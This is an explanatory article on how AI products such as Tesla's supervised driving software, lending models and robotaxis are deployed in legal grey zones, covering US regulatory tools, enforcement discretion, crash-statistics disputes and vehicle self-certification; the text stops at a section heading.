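# Deploying AI before the rules exist: legal grey zones in driving, finance and health

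## What a legal grey zone is, and what firms and authorities can do in one

A legal grey zone is a period in which people use a product while the law on it is missing, unclear, unenforced or temporarily waived. Products built on artificial intelligence (AI) often pass through one. Carmakers sell software that steers on public roads, lenders use statistical models to predict who will repay, and chatbots answer questions that people used to take to a doctor. Lawmakers wrote most of the rules in these fields for human drivers, loan officers and physicians. Some grey zones end within months, when an authority bans the product or writes a rule for it, and others last for years. Meanwhile, the public bears risks that nobody has fully measured, but may also get a useful product years before a full approval process would have allowed it.

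*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly twice as many as in 2024, and enacted almost 150. A statute fills a gap in the law, but it also creates new uncertainty about whom it covers and when it takes effect.

### Four situations

- No rule exists. By a 2014 count that Barry and Pollman (2016) cite in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, only four US states and the District of Columbia had passed laws specific to driverless cars, which Google was already developing.
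- A rule exists but its reach is unclear. Most large US cities required taxis to hold a special licence when Uber began to match riders with private drivers through an app, and few people could say with confidence whether those rules caught it.
- A rule applies but the authority does not enforce it. Since January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has chosen not to act against some software that gives doctors a single recommendation, although it still reads the statute as covering such software.
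- A rule applies and the authority formally waives it. The US road safety regulator can exempt a carmaker from standards that assume a steering wheel.

A firm's legal position depends on whether a rule is missing, unclear, unenforced or waived. Where no specific rule exists, the firm breaks none, though the general law of negligence and fraud still applies. Where a rule's reach is unclear, the firm is relying on an interpretation that may prove wrong, and a court that later settles the question will normally apply its reading to what the firm has already done. A firm that benefits from non-enforcement is breaking the law and relies on officials continuing not to enforce the rule. A firm with a waiver is within the law as long as it meets the waiver's conditions.

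Real cases do not fit these categories neatly. A legislature can create something close to a waiver by postponing its own law. Colorado enacted an AI Act in May 2024 to curb discrimination by high-risk systems. Curl and Rozenshtein report that by March 2026 the state had postponed the Act's duties until at least June of that year.

### The authority's tools

An authority facing a new product has more options than banning or approving it. The table runs from the weakest commitment to the firmest.

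| Tool | Who issues it | Can the authority take it back? | Does it stop courts, states or injured people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nobody; the authority just does not act | At any moment, without notice | No |
| Guidance | An authority, for everyone in a field | Yes, by withdrawing or rewriting it | No; a court may read the law differently |
| Announced enforcement discretion | An authority, for a class of products | Yes | No |
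| No-action letter | An authority, to a named firm | Yes, often with some protection for past conduct | No |
| Regulatory sandbox | An authority, to firms it selects | Yes, on the scheme's terms | Sometimes, if a statute gives that protection |
| Exemption | An authority that a statute empowers to grant it | As the statute allows | It lifts the named requirements; claims for injury remain |

An authority's silence is the hardest response to interpret, because the authority may have judged the product harmless, may lack the staff to pursue it, or may not have noticed it.

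Guidance is an authority's published reading of the law. *Good guidance practices* (2019), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines FDA guidance as documents that describe the agency's interpretation of, or policy on, a regulatory issue. The FDA says its guidance represents its "current thinking" and binds neither the agency nor the public, so a firm may take another approach that satisfies the statute. Firms mostly follow guidance anyway because it is the best available indication of what the agency will do. The law professors Tim Wu and Nathan Cortez disagree over whether such informal rules suit new technology.

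Agencies can withdraw guidance quickly. On 12 May 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US agency for consumer finance law, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025). The Bureau said the withdrawal was not necessarily final. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable reminded clients that federal and state enforcement and private lawsuits would continue.

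Purely voluntary schemes are weaker still. An executive order of June 2026 asks AI companies to submit frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, and rules out mandatory licensing. The Federation of American Scientists, in *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026), calls this a textbook case of soft law because a company that ignores the review faces no enforceable penalty.

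Announced enforcement discretion goes further than guidance. The authority accepts that a rule covers the conduct but publicly declares that it will not enforce it. The FDA's January 2026 policy on clinical decision support, which is software that helps clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment, is an example. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the agency kept its interpretation of the statute and only extended discretion to software that gives one recommendation where only one is "clinically appropriate". The FDA did not define how a developer should judge that, and a developer who judges it wrongly is subject to the full rule.

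In a no-action letter, a regulator makes a similar promise to one firm about one described product. Under the CFPB's *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), a letter would last two years, during which the Bureau would bring no action against the product under the laws named in the letter. The Bureau could end the letter early if the firm broke its terms, the product did not perform as the firm had predicted, or the law changed. It would then not punish past conduct unless the firm's failure to comply in good faith had harmed consumers or the Bureau had issued the letter unlawfully. The Bureau would take no position in the letter on whether the product was legal. The letter also would not bind states or private plaintiffs, who could still sue over the same product.

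The CFPB issued that policy in January 2025 and withdrew it four months later as one of the 67 documents. It had adopted an earlier policy in 2019 and rescinded it in 2022.

A regulatory sandbox lets selected firms test a product under supervision for a limited time, sometimes with relaxed rules. Schemes vary, and the protection they give depends on the statute behind them. The CFPB's *Policy Statement on Compliance Assistance Sandbox Approvals* (2025), which the Bureau withdrew on the same day as its policy on no-action letters, relied on provisions in three consumer credit and payments statutes. Those provisions shield a firm from liability for acts it does in good faith in line with an official approval, and on their face they cover private claims under those statutes too. But the Bureau also wrote in the policy that an approval could not bind state or private plaintiffs, the same sentence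 it used for no-action letters, and a court would have had to reconcile that with the statutes.

The CFPB also found evidence that Payactiv, the only paycheck-advance lender it had approved under the sandbox, was presenting the approval to customers as an endorsement. In June 2022 the CFPB warned that it might end the approval, and Payactiv asked it to do so.

An exemption is formal permission under a statute to depart from named requirements, usually with conditions and an end date. It is the firmest tool because the legislature has authorised it in advance and set the grounds on which the authority may grant it. But it does not settle who pays after an accident. Under the US vehicle safety statute, a carmaker that meets every federal standard can still be liable to an injured person at common law, and a carmaker with an exemption is unlikely to be better protected.

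### Why US courts rarely review a decision not to enforce

Someone who thinks an authority is being too patient might ask a court to order it to act. In the United States this seldom works because of the Supreme Court's decision in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985).

Prisoners awaiting execution by lethal injection in Oklahoma and Texas petitioned the FDA for warnings on the drugs' labels, seizure of prison stocks, and prosecutions. The agency had approved the drugs for medical purposes but not for executions, and the prisoners argued that untrained staff would probably administer them and that death might be slow and painful. The FDA Commissioner refused, writing that the agency's jurisdiction was unclear. The Commissioner added that the agency could decline to act even with clear jurisdiction, since it generally pursued unapproved uses only where it saw a serious danger to public health or a blatant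 scheme to defraud. A federal appeals court found the refusal irrational and sent the case back, directing the FDA to fulfil its statutory function.

The Supreme Court reversed. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs lawsuits against federal agencies, does not let courts review decisions that the law commits to an agency's discretion. Justice Rehnquist, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that courts should presume that a refusal to enforce is such a decision. An agency is better placed than a judge to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether the agency would win, and whether its staff have something more important to do. An agency that does nothing also exercises no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property. Declining to enforce resembles a prosecutor's decision not to indict, which US courts have long left to the executive.

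A statute can rebut the presumption by giving the agency guidelines to follow. One labour law did so by providing that the Secretary of Labor "shall" investigate a complaint about a union election and "shall" sue on finding probable cause. In a footnote, the Court also left open whether the presumption applies when an agency refuses to act solely because it believes it lacks jurisdiction, or when it has consciously adopted a general policy so extreme that it abdicates its duties. Justice Brennan, concurring, added refusals to enforce a regulation still in force and refusals that violate constitutional rights. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but thought the presumption was at odds with the rule of law. He would have had courts review refusals like any other agency action, deferring to the agency where nothing suggested abuse.

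The footnote matters more for grey zones than the holding because the prisoners challenged a single refusal to enforce, whereas a published promise not to enforce against a whole class of products is a general policy. The exact legal limit on such policies is unclear. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) collects Supreme Court statements that prosecutorial discretion is absolute, and others that agencies may not simply disregard their statutory responsibilities. The Court has also made it hard for people who complain of government inaction to show standing, the personal stake that a plaintiff needs.

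An agency's choice not to act does not stop others with standing from suing a firm for civil liability, as Dowd notes in a summary, *Heckler v. Chaney (1985)*. An injured person still needs a law to sue under. Only the government can enforce the federal drug and device statute, so a patient hurt by unapproved medical software would generally have to rely on state law on negligence or defective products.

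### The firm's choices, and the sum behind them

A firm unsure whether its product is legal can ask the regulator before launching it, but asking takes time and can reveal the firm's plans to competitors. Under the CFPB's 2025 policy on no-action letters, the Bureau would have posted the application for 60 days of public comment, invited the firm's competitors to apply for the same letter, and barred the recipient from advertising it.

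A firm can declare itself compliant where the law allows it. Under the US system of self-certification, carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the regulator checks only afterwards, if at all.

A firm can describe its product so that a rule does not cover it. Software described as "assisting" a driver falls outside rules for driverless cars, and an app described as offering "wellness" may fall outside rules for medical devices. Barry and Pollman observe that a motivated firm can often create a grey area by arguing that officials cannot have meant to cover a business that did not exist when they wrote the rule.

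A firm can also launch its product and wait to see how regulators respond. Uber reportedly received a cease-and-desist demand from regulators in San Francisco, its first city, and ignored it. Barry and Pollman quote a technology investor, Yishan Wong, who argues that this approach is worthwhile because an online firm can grow into a global business before lawmakers can debate, pass and enforce a rule against it, and because its officers risk little personally.

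An invented example makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose an AI product would earn its maker $10 million a year, and approval takes two years. Launching now therefore brings in $20 million that waiting would forgo. The firm reckons there is a 30% chance that the authority will act, in which case it will pay a $10 million fine and $15 million to refit the product. With *G* for the gain from early entry, *p* for the chance of enforcement, *F* for the fine and *R* for the refit:

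net gain = *G* − *p*(*F* + *R*) = 20 − 0.3 × (10 + 15) = $12.5 million

The firm launches. It would launch at any chance of enforcement below 80%, since 20 ÷ 25 = 0.8.

The firm's formula leaves out injuries caused by the product. If the product reaches 100,000 people a year and injures one in 10,000 who would otherwise have been fine, at a cost of $1 million each, it causes 20 injuries and $20 million of harm over two years. The fine isn't a loss to society as a whole, because it only moves money to the treasury, so the total becomes 20 − (0.3 × 15) − 20, a loss of $4.5 million (ignoring whatever users gain beyond the price they pay). Lawsuits can make the firm pay for some of the harm. But if the injured recover a quarter of their losses, the firm still comes out $7.5 million ahead. It would prefer to wait only if they recovered more than 62.5%.

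The missing term can also have the opposite sign. If the product prevents 20 such injuries, the firm gets no credit for that either, and two years of waiting costs the public $20 million. Nobody can tell which case applies without knowing how many people the product reached and what happened to them.

### Firms that plan to change the law

Some firms try to lower the chance of enforcement, which is fixed in the sum above. Pollman and Barry named this strategy in *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, published in 2017 from a 2016 draft. A regulatory entrepreneur goes into a business knowing that its success depends on changing the law, and plans from the outset to change it. Ordinary corporate lobbying mostly defends a business that is already legal, whereas a regulatory entrepreneur starts one that may not be, grows "too big to ban" before officials can respond, and then mobilises its customers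 politically.

Barry and Pollman describe how this went in Virginia, where the motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its Virginia users the contact details of the official involved, who received hundreds of angry emails within days. Uber also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. Uber received a temporary operating permit some weeks later.

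Barry and Pollman argue that, for such a firm, a regulator's credible commitment not to enforce the law works as well as amending it. This is why the weaker tools in the table can matter so much commercially, whatever their legal force.

Pollman and Barry do not treat all of this as abuse. Some laws survive because they give a small group a large benefit at a small cost to everyone else, so ordinary citizens have no reason to fight them. Their example is the state laws that force carmakers to sell through independent dealers. The big manufacturers had failed for decades to weaken these laws, but Tesla, which had built its business on direct sales, made progress within a few years. However, a firm will use the same power for whatever suits it, and the customers it mobilises are poorly placed to judge harm to other people, such as pedestrians, who have no app through which to sign a petition.

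### Why early control lacks knowledge and late control lacks power

The British scholar David Collingridge described the regulator's side of the problem in 1980, in a passage quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Early on, when society could still control a technology, it does not know enough about the harm to justify doing so, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In the invented example, the refit cost *R* grows with every customer. A large *R* gives the firm a reason not to launch recklessly, but once it has launched, *R* is its best argument against a new rule. Entrenchment is the process by which a tolerated practice becomes too expensive or too popular to change. Lawmakers often concede to it by exempting products already on the market from the new rule, which lawyers call grandfathering.

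Genus and Stirling find that many writers cite Collingridge's dilemma but few engage closely with the rest of his argument, which includes remedies. He proposed keeping several technical options open, favouring designs that society can easily correct, making systems tolerant of error, and managing entrenchment as it happens.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* checks the dilemma against history. Industrial countries managed to clean up cars even after putting millions of dirty ones on the road, partly because a new machine can do damage through mechanisms that scientists already understand. Aviation became very safe because a small number of competent organisations run it and build precaution into equipment and training. Control has been less successful where the mechanism of harm was new, where the risk depended on how people responded to the technology, or where the technology was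 a diffuse, general capability. Several AI products seem to be of this harder kind. The danger of driving software that needs human supervision depends largely on whether the person keeps watching, and people can use a general chatbot as a therapist even if nobody designed it for that.

### Questions for each case

If early control is hard because too little is known, the best argument for a grey zone is that it lets people learn about a product while control is still possible. Whether it does depends on details that vary by product, and five questions identify them.

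1. Is the exposure known? Exposure means the miles, loans, prescriptions or users over which someone counts incidents. Ten crashes in 10,000 miles and ten in 10 million are very different findings.
2. Is there a fair comparison? A crash rate on dry motorways tells little beside a rate for all human driving in all weather, and a lending model deserves comparison with the lending it replaced.
3. Is the data public? A firm that holds the only record of its failures can choose which of them an authority hears about, and outsiders cannot check the count.
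4. Can someone stop the product? This takes legal power and also a practical means, such as a software update or a licence to revoke, and an official willing to face the customers.
5. Does the tolerance expire? With an end date, the firm has to come back and make its case on the evidence. Without one, the authority has to start the fight, against a product that has more users every month.

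## Tesla's supervised driving software and the drivers who stop supervising

Tesla, the US electric carmaker, sells software that steers, brakes, changes lanes and responds to traffic lights while a person in the driver's seat watches the road. The company calls it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and has offered it to American customers since 2020. The software falls outside the rules for driverless cars because a human has to supervise it, but some of its users have stopped doing so.

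### Who is driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. In a Level 2 system, also called a supervised driving system, the software steers and controls the speed, but a human remains the driver and has to monitor the road at every moment. From Level 3 upwards, the software does the whole driving task within set conditions and is called an automated driving system. The levels describe how the work is divided between the human and the software, not how well the software drives. A car that crosses a city without the driver touching anything is still at Level 2 if its maker tells the driver to supervise.

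Tesla classifies FSD as Level 2. No federal safety standard specifies how well Level 2 software must drive or how closely it must monitor the driver. Under self-certification, Tesla therefore had nothing to certify FSD against and needed no permission to release it or update it over the internet. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, can intervene only if it finds a safety defect.

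State traffic law governs the driver, who at Level 2 is the person in the driver's seat. When NHTSA opened one of its inquiries with *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), it wrote that the driver "remains fully responsible at all times for driving the vehicle". The federal government therefore regulates the car and the states regulate the driver, but neither had settled how much the car must do to keep the driver's attention.

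### Approval first: the Netherlands and the EU

Carmakers need type approval, an authority's certificate that a vehicle or component meets the rules, before they can sell in the European Union. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, tested FSD for more than 18 months before approving it on 10 April 2026. According to heise's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands*, the EU had no common rules for such a system, so RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval regulation, an exception for new technology. The approval was provisional and covered only the Netherlands, but other member states could accept it.

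The driver remains responsible under the Dutch approval too. RDW warns that the European software differs from the American version, so its findings do not apply to the United States.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, objected within a week. ETSC wrote in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) that the software's functions seemed to exceed even what a forthcoming amendment to the UN rules on driver assistance would allow. It had already criticised that amendment for permitting hands-off use and manoeuvres that the car starts by itself.

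Needing prior approval gave Tesla a reason to press the regulator. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show*, reports on emails obtained by Reuters in which Tesla pushed the Dutch regulator, RDW, to scale back its review and balked at a bill of €365,000. But the approval process also changed the product. Tesla now sells the software in Europe as Tesla Assisted Driving, after regulators objected to the old name. In November 2026 RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce how far the software may exceed the speed limit, from 50% to 10%, according to Afonso (2026) in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*.

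EU-wide approval needs a vote of the member states, and committees of this kind require the support of 15 of the 27, representing 65% of the EU's population. Italy's endorsement in November brought Tesla's total to 12, by Prior's (2026) count. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two committee meetings discussed the file without voting, and that a vote then appeared on a draft agenda for the first time, for 15 December 2026. The European Commission wants further safety changes before any EU-wide approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

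### "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes"

On 4 December 2025 a Tesla owner asked on X whether he could now text while FSD drove, since he had been on his phone for a long time. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the answer quoted above. Rogelberg (2025), in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text*, notes that texting at the wheel is illegal almost everywhere in the United States except Montana. Those bans apply to the driver and Musk can't waive them, so an owner who relied on his answer would have had no defence against a ticket.

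Tesla's Model Y manual contradicted him, at least for Autopilot, the company's more basic driver-assistance package. It told owners not to use handheld devices and warned that the car would display a reminder if the cabin camera detected one.

That camera is the main safeguard that keeps the driver supervising. In the European version, as RDW describes it, sensors check whether the driver's eyes are on the road and whether their hands are free to take the wheel. If the driver looks away for too long, the car gives a series of signals that require a response. If the driver keeps ignoring the road, the software can't be turned on for a while. Tesla can make these checks stricter or looser with an update. A month before his post, Musk told shareholders that the car was "a little strict about keeping eyes on the road" and that he expected to allow texting within a month or two.

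By August 2026, drivers were posting evidence that the driver-monitoring camera could fail. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of a driver fully asleep while the car drove on, another playing a video game with a controller and boasting that he had beaten the eye-tracking camera, and others watching live television or typing on a laptop. One picture shows a $20 bill hanging over the camera. These examples prove that drivers can defeat the monitoring but not how many do, because drivers who watch the road have little reason to post videos.

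Tesla's marketing shows similar scenes. In July 2026 NHTSA sent the company 15 examples of public statements and asked whether each implied more automation than the car has. One was Musk's answer about texting. Another was a video Musk shared, in which a driver makes and drinks an espresso, leans back out of reach of the wheel and says he could take a nap. A third, from Tesla's own account, showed drivers dancing.

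### Who answers for a crash

A crash that follows may lead to a prosecution, a civil lawsuit, or both, and the two can have different outcomes. Two cases from 2019 involving Autopilot, also a Level 2 system, show how.

In Gardena, California, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people in another car. Federal investigators confirmed that Autopilot was on. Los Angeles prosecutors charged the driver, but not Tesla, with vehicular manslaughter. He pleaded no contest and received probation in 2023. The decision to charge only him follows from Autopilot's Level 2 classification, which treats the human as the driver and therefore as the one who ran the light.

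In Key Largo, Florida, a driver using Autopilot bent down to find a phone he had dropped. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle and the couple standing beside it, killing a young woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found him 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, and ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company contested the verdict. A civil jury can divide blame in a way that a traffic code does not, so telling the driver to supervise does not fully protect the manufacturer from liability.

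Car records are important evidence in these disputes. In June 2026 a Tesla hit a house near Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The National Transportation Safety Board reported that the driver had overridden FSD by fully pressing the accelerator (ABC13 Houston, *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph*, 2026). Texas authorities have charged him with manslaughter, and the victim's family is suing him and Tesla (KPRC AM 950, *NTSB Says Tesla Driver Fully Accelerated Before Deadly Crash*, 2026). The crash is poor evidence of how FSD drives, but it may matter for Tesla's liability, since the Florida driver also had his foot on the accelerator and the jury still held Tesla partly responsible.

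### From complaint to recall

NHTSA responds to a suspected defect in three main steps. In a preliminary evaluation, its Office of Defects Investigation collects complaints and crash reports and questions the manufacturer. It then either closes the file or upgrades it to an engineering analysis, a deeper technical study. According to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*, the agency has to complete this analysis before it can seek a recall. If the company refuses to recall the cars, NHTSA can order a recall after a public hearing, and the company can challenge the order in court.

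In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. It delivered the fix as an online update, so owners did not have to take their cars to a garage.

Two inquiries into FSD were under way in 2026.

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 17 October 2024 | 7 October 2025 |
| Vehicles | 2,410,002, then 3,203,754 after the upgrade | 2,882,566 |
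| Suspected defect | The software misses the fact that glare, fog or dust has impaired its cameras, or warns the driver too late | The software runs red lights, enters oncoming lanes or uses the wrong lane at junctions |
| Crashes counted | 9 | 14 |
| Casualties | 1 death, 1 injury | 23 injuries, no deaths |
| Stage | Engineering analysis since 18 March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation |

The visibility inquiry concerns Tesla's decision to rely on cameras alone. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and used separate software to detect when the cameras' view was impaired. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, that software gave an alert only immediately before impact or not at all. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash that had happened seven months earlier.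 By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, so NHTSA believes the count may be too low. NHTSA was also looking at six more incidents.

The upgrade took 17 months, and the agency was still gathering facts afterwards. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), dated 2 July, contained 24 numbered requests to Tesla. The agency wanted everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". It asked why a 2024 update had changed the degraded-vision alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. It also told Tesla to list every activity that a driver may acceptably do while the software drives. Nobody had required the company to do this before millions of cars had the product. Answers were due on 12 August,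 with fines of up to $27,874 a day for failing to respond.

The traffic-violation inquiry tests the legal idea that the driver is always responsible, because NHTSA is examining whether FSD makes some moves too suddenly for supervision to help. The agency had six reports of crashes in which a car entered a junction against a red light, and at least some of those cars seem to have stopped completely first. A driver who sees the car waiting at a light has little reason to expect it to set off. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested that the fault was repeatable, and Tesla has since taken action there.

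On 3 December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla detailed questions in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), asking it to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened. By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports from manufacturers' mandatory crash reporting and four media reports. The inquiry was still open in March 2026, when Electrek counted three concurrent federal investigations of the software in *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

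The nine visibility crashes come with no figure for how many miles FSD drove in glare, fog and dust. The number of cars is a poor substitute, because some owners use FSD daily and others hardly at all. A useful comparison would need those miles, and the crash rate of people driving without FSD in the same conditions.

### Is it safer than a human driver?

Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one with a human driver, the company's chair repeated the figure to shareholders, and Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In May 2026 the Reuters reporters Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy published an investigation of the statistics behind such claims. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal built on it to set out four problems in a letter to NHTSA, released by Markey's office (2026).

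- Tesla counted its own crashes when an airbag deployed, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed. Towing follows many milder crashes. Federal figures for airbag crashes exist, and Tesla did not use them.
- Tesla compared its cars with the average car on US roads, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features.
- Tesla counted a crash against FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of the impact. The federal reporting order uses 30 seconds. A driver who sees trouble and takes over six seconds before a collision disappears from Tesla's count.
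- Tesla's cars report crashes automatically over a mobile connection, and a violent enough crash can destroy the equipment that sends the report.

The first problem alone can make Teslas look much safer than other cars even if they aren't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary drivers have a towed-vehicle crash every 500,000 miles and an airbag crash every 1.5 million. An average Tesla fleet would also have an airbag crash every 1.5 million miles, but it would look three times safer because Tesla's method compares its airbag crashes with other drivers' towed-vehicle crashes.

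All four problems make the software look safer, but they do not show that it is worse than a human, and it might still prove safer in a fair comparison. That comparison would also need figures by road type, which the senators want NHTSA to require, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile than cities and drivers choose where to switch the software on. Even figures by road type would favour the software if drivers took over whenever a junction looked difficult, leaving it the easier miles. NHTSA does not collect mileage in its routine crash reporting. It has demanded mileage figures from Tesla in both inquiries, but Tesla can ask the agency to keep its answers confidential.

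RDW made a better comparison. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, RDW compared data from test cars using FSD in Europe with data from the newest Teslas without it, which removes the difference in age and make. RDW also ran more than 1,000 tests of its own. It has published few of the numbers, though, citing commercial secrecy. It first described the system as safer than other driver assistance systems, but after a parliamentary debate in June 2026 it called the system "at least as safe".

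RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas drove about 24 million kilometres, or about 600 kilometres per car, with no "relevant incidents" after the approval. Even at the US rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, which is higher than the Dutch rate, human driving over that distance would result in about 0.2 deaths on average. The clean record is therefore reassuring about frequent failures but is almost no evidence about fatal ones. RDW will keep counting incidents, and for now Tesla must report monthly instead of annually.

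### The argument that people text anyway

Musk defended texting at the wheel by telling shareholders "that's really what people want to do". There is a serious argument for allowing it. Drivers already text, even where it is illegal, and distracted driving killed 3,275 people in the United States in 2023. If the car keeps warning them about looking at a phone, some will switch the software off and text while steering with a knee, so it might be safer to let them text with the software on.

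Whether that is right depends on how much more people would text once Tesla allowed it. Let *a* be the crash rate with the software on and an attentive driver, *b* the rate with the software on and a texting driver, and *c* the rate when someone texts while driving by hand. Say people now text by hand for a share *s* of their miles, and would text for a share *u*, all of it with the software on, if Tesla let them. Permission reduces crashes only if

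*u*(*b* − *a*) < *s*(*c* − *a*)

With invented values again of *a* = 1, *b* = 2, *c* = 5 and *s* = 5%, the right-hand side is 0.2, so permission helps as long as people text for less than 20% of their miles, four times the original 5%. If texting slows drivers' reactions enough to raise *b* to 4, the limit falls to under 7%, and a small increase in texting eliminates the benefit.

So the case depends largely on *b*, which cannot be estimated from Tesla's safety statistics. Musk said that the company would look closely at those statistics before allowing texting, but they come from drivers whom the car was still prompting to watch the road. Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that existing safety assessments would no longer apply if drivers could text, because the human's role would have changed. In its July request, NHTSA asked Tesla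 for its research on how quickly drivers react when they must take over, and for its assessment of how each activity Tesla considers acceptable affects their ability to do so.

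## Robotaxis without steering wheels: Zoox asked for an exemption, Tesla certified itself

The maker of a car with no steering wheel or pedals cannot rely on a human to supervise it, the way Tesla does with FSD. Existing rules also pose a problem, because several federal safety standards call for equipment that only a human driver would use. Two American companies carry passengers in such cars. Amazon-owned Zoox runs a carriage-style robotaxi that can drive in either direction, and Tesla runs the two-seat Cybercab.

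In 2026, Zoox received the permission it had asked for, while Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and came under NHTSA investigation (Stan 2026, *Tesla self-certified the Cybercab. NHTSA is now investigating*). Zoox had also self-certified, in 2022, and asked for an exemption only after NHTSA had challenged that certification for almost three years.

### How a carmaker certifies a car

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards set minimum performance requirements for brakes, lights, mirrors, airbags and other vehicle parts. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 forbids a company to sell a vehicle or put it into interstate commerce unless the vehicle meets every applicable standard and the company has certified that it does.

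Under self-certification, the manufacturer works out which standards apply to its design, checks the design against them and attaches a label to the vehicle. It can use physical tests, computer simulation, engineering analysis or technical judgement, and it does not have to send NHTSA any evidence. It must take reasonable care, and it may not certify a car if it has reason to know that the certificate is materially false or misleading.

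Zoox (2022) explained to NHTSA how it had done this. It classified its robotaxi as a passenger car, listed the standards for that class, and judged which requirements applied to its design. It used NHTSA's published test methods unchanged for 20 standards and adjusted them slightly for four. For three more, it devised its own way of applying the controls, presumably because the car had no pedal for a tester to press.

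As with FSD, no federal standard covers how well the software drives, so the doubt about the robotaxi comes from its body and controls. Zoox also tested its driving software in Toyota Highlanders, which pose little difficulty under the federal standards because they have a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors.

### Rules that assume a driver

NHTSA went through the awkward passages in its *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc*, a list of compulsory questions it sent in September 2022.

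Some requirements refer to a driver. Certain controls must be where the driver can operate them, and certain warning lights where the driver can see them. The regulations define the driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control system. A car with no steering control has no such occupant, so a manufacturer can argue that these requirements don't apply to the car.

Other standards do not mention a driver. The wiper standard reads "each vehicle shall have a power-driven windshield wiping system", and the brake standard reads "the service brakes shall be activated by means of a foot control". Zoox had posted online that its vehicle did not need wipers for visibility because "Zoox isn't a car", although it had certified the vehicle as a passenger car.

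The standards also require turn signals to cancel themselves when the steering wheel rotates, and many distinguish the front of a vehicle from the rear, though either end could be the front in a car that drives both ways.

### Can a standard be inapplicable to a car without the part?

In its November 2022 reply, Zoox argued at length that it can. NHTSA published the letter with most answers to individual questions blacked out, but left the legal argument readable.

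Zoox's argument starts from the Act, which defines a safety standard as a minimum standard for performance. Zoox reads this to mean that NHTSA should set how well a car must do something, such as stop, and leave the design to the manufacturer. It therefore argues that a requirement for specific hardware must be read according to its safety purpose. For example, a mirror lets a human driver see behind the car, so a car that watches the road with sensors does not need one.

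Zoox then pointed to occasions when NHTSA had read old wording generously. In 1999, NHTSA considered a hybrid car whose engine stopped and restarted by itself, which the literal text of a 1968 standard did not allow. The agency said it would update the text and, in the meantime, interpret it to allow the car. In 2016, it read a rule requiring a driver to press the brake as allowing the car to apply the brake itself. In December 2020, it published a notice accepting that a manufacturer acting in good faith and with reasonable care may certify a car even if NHTSA cannot run its own test on it.

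NHTSA relied on the same 2020 notice, in which it had also written that the maker of a car without a brake pedal could not certify that the car met the foot-control requirement. The two statements are compatible because a test method is different from a requirement. If a car has a foot brake that the agency's usual equipment cannot reach, its maker can show by other means that the brake works, but a car with no foot brake fails the requirement under any test.

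The precedents also help Zoox less than they seem to, because in the 1999 and 2016 cases NHTSA interpreted the standards itself, in letters to companies, whereas Zoox made its own interpretation and then told the agency. If a company could make a standard inapplicable by leaving out the part it regulates, there would be little need for the exemption process.

NHTSA seems to have the stronger case on the foot brake and the wipers, where the requirements are unconditional. Zoox's case is stronger on requirements that depend on a driver, and it could point out that NHTSA had already accepted that a driver's seat and some manual controls are unnecessary. Zoox settled with the agency, so the inquiry produced no court ruling on the question.

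### Zoox's path to an exemption

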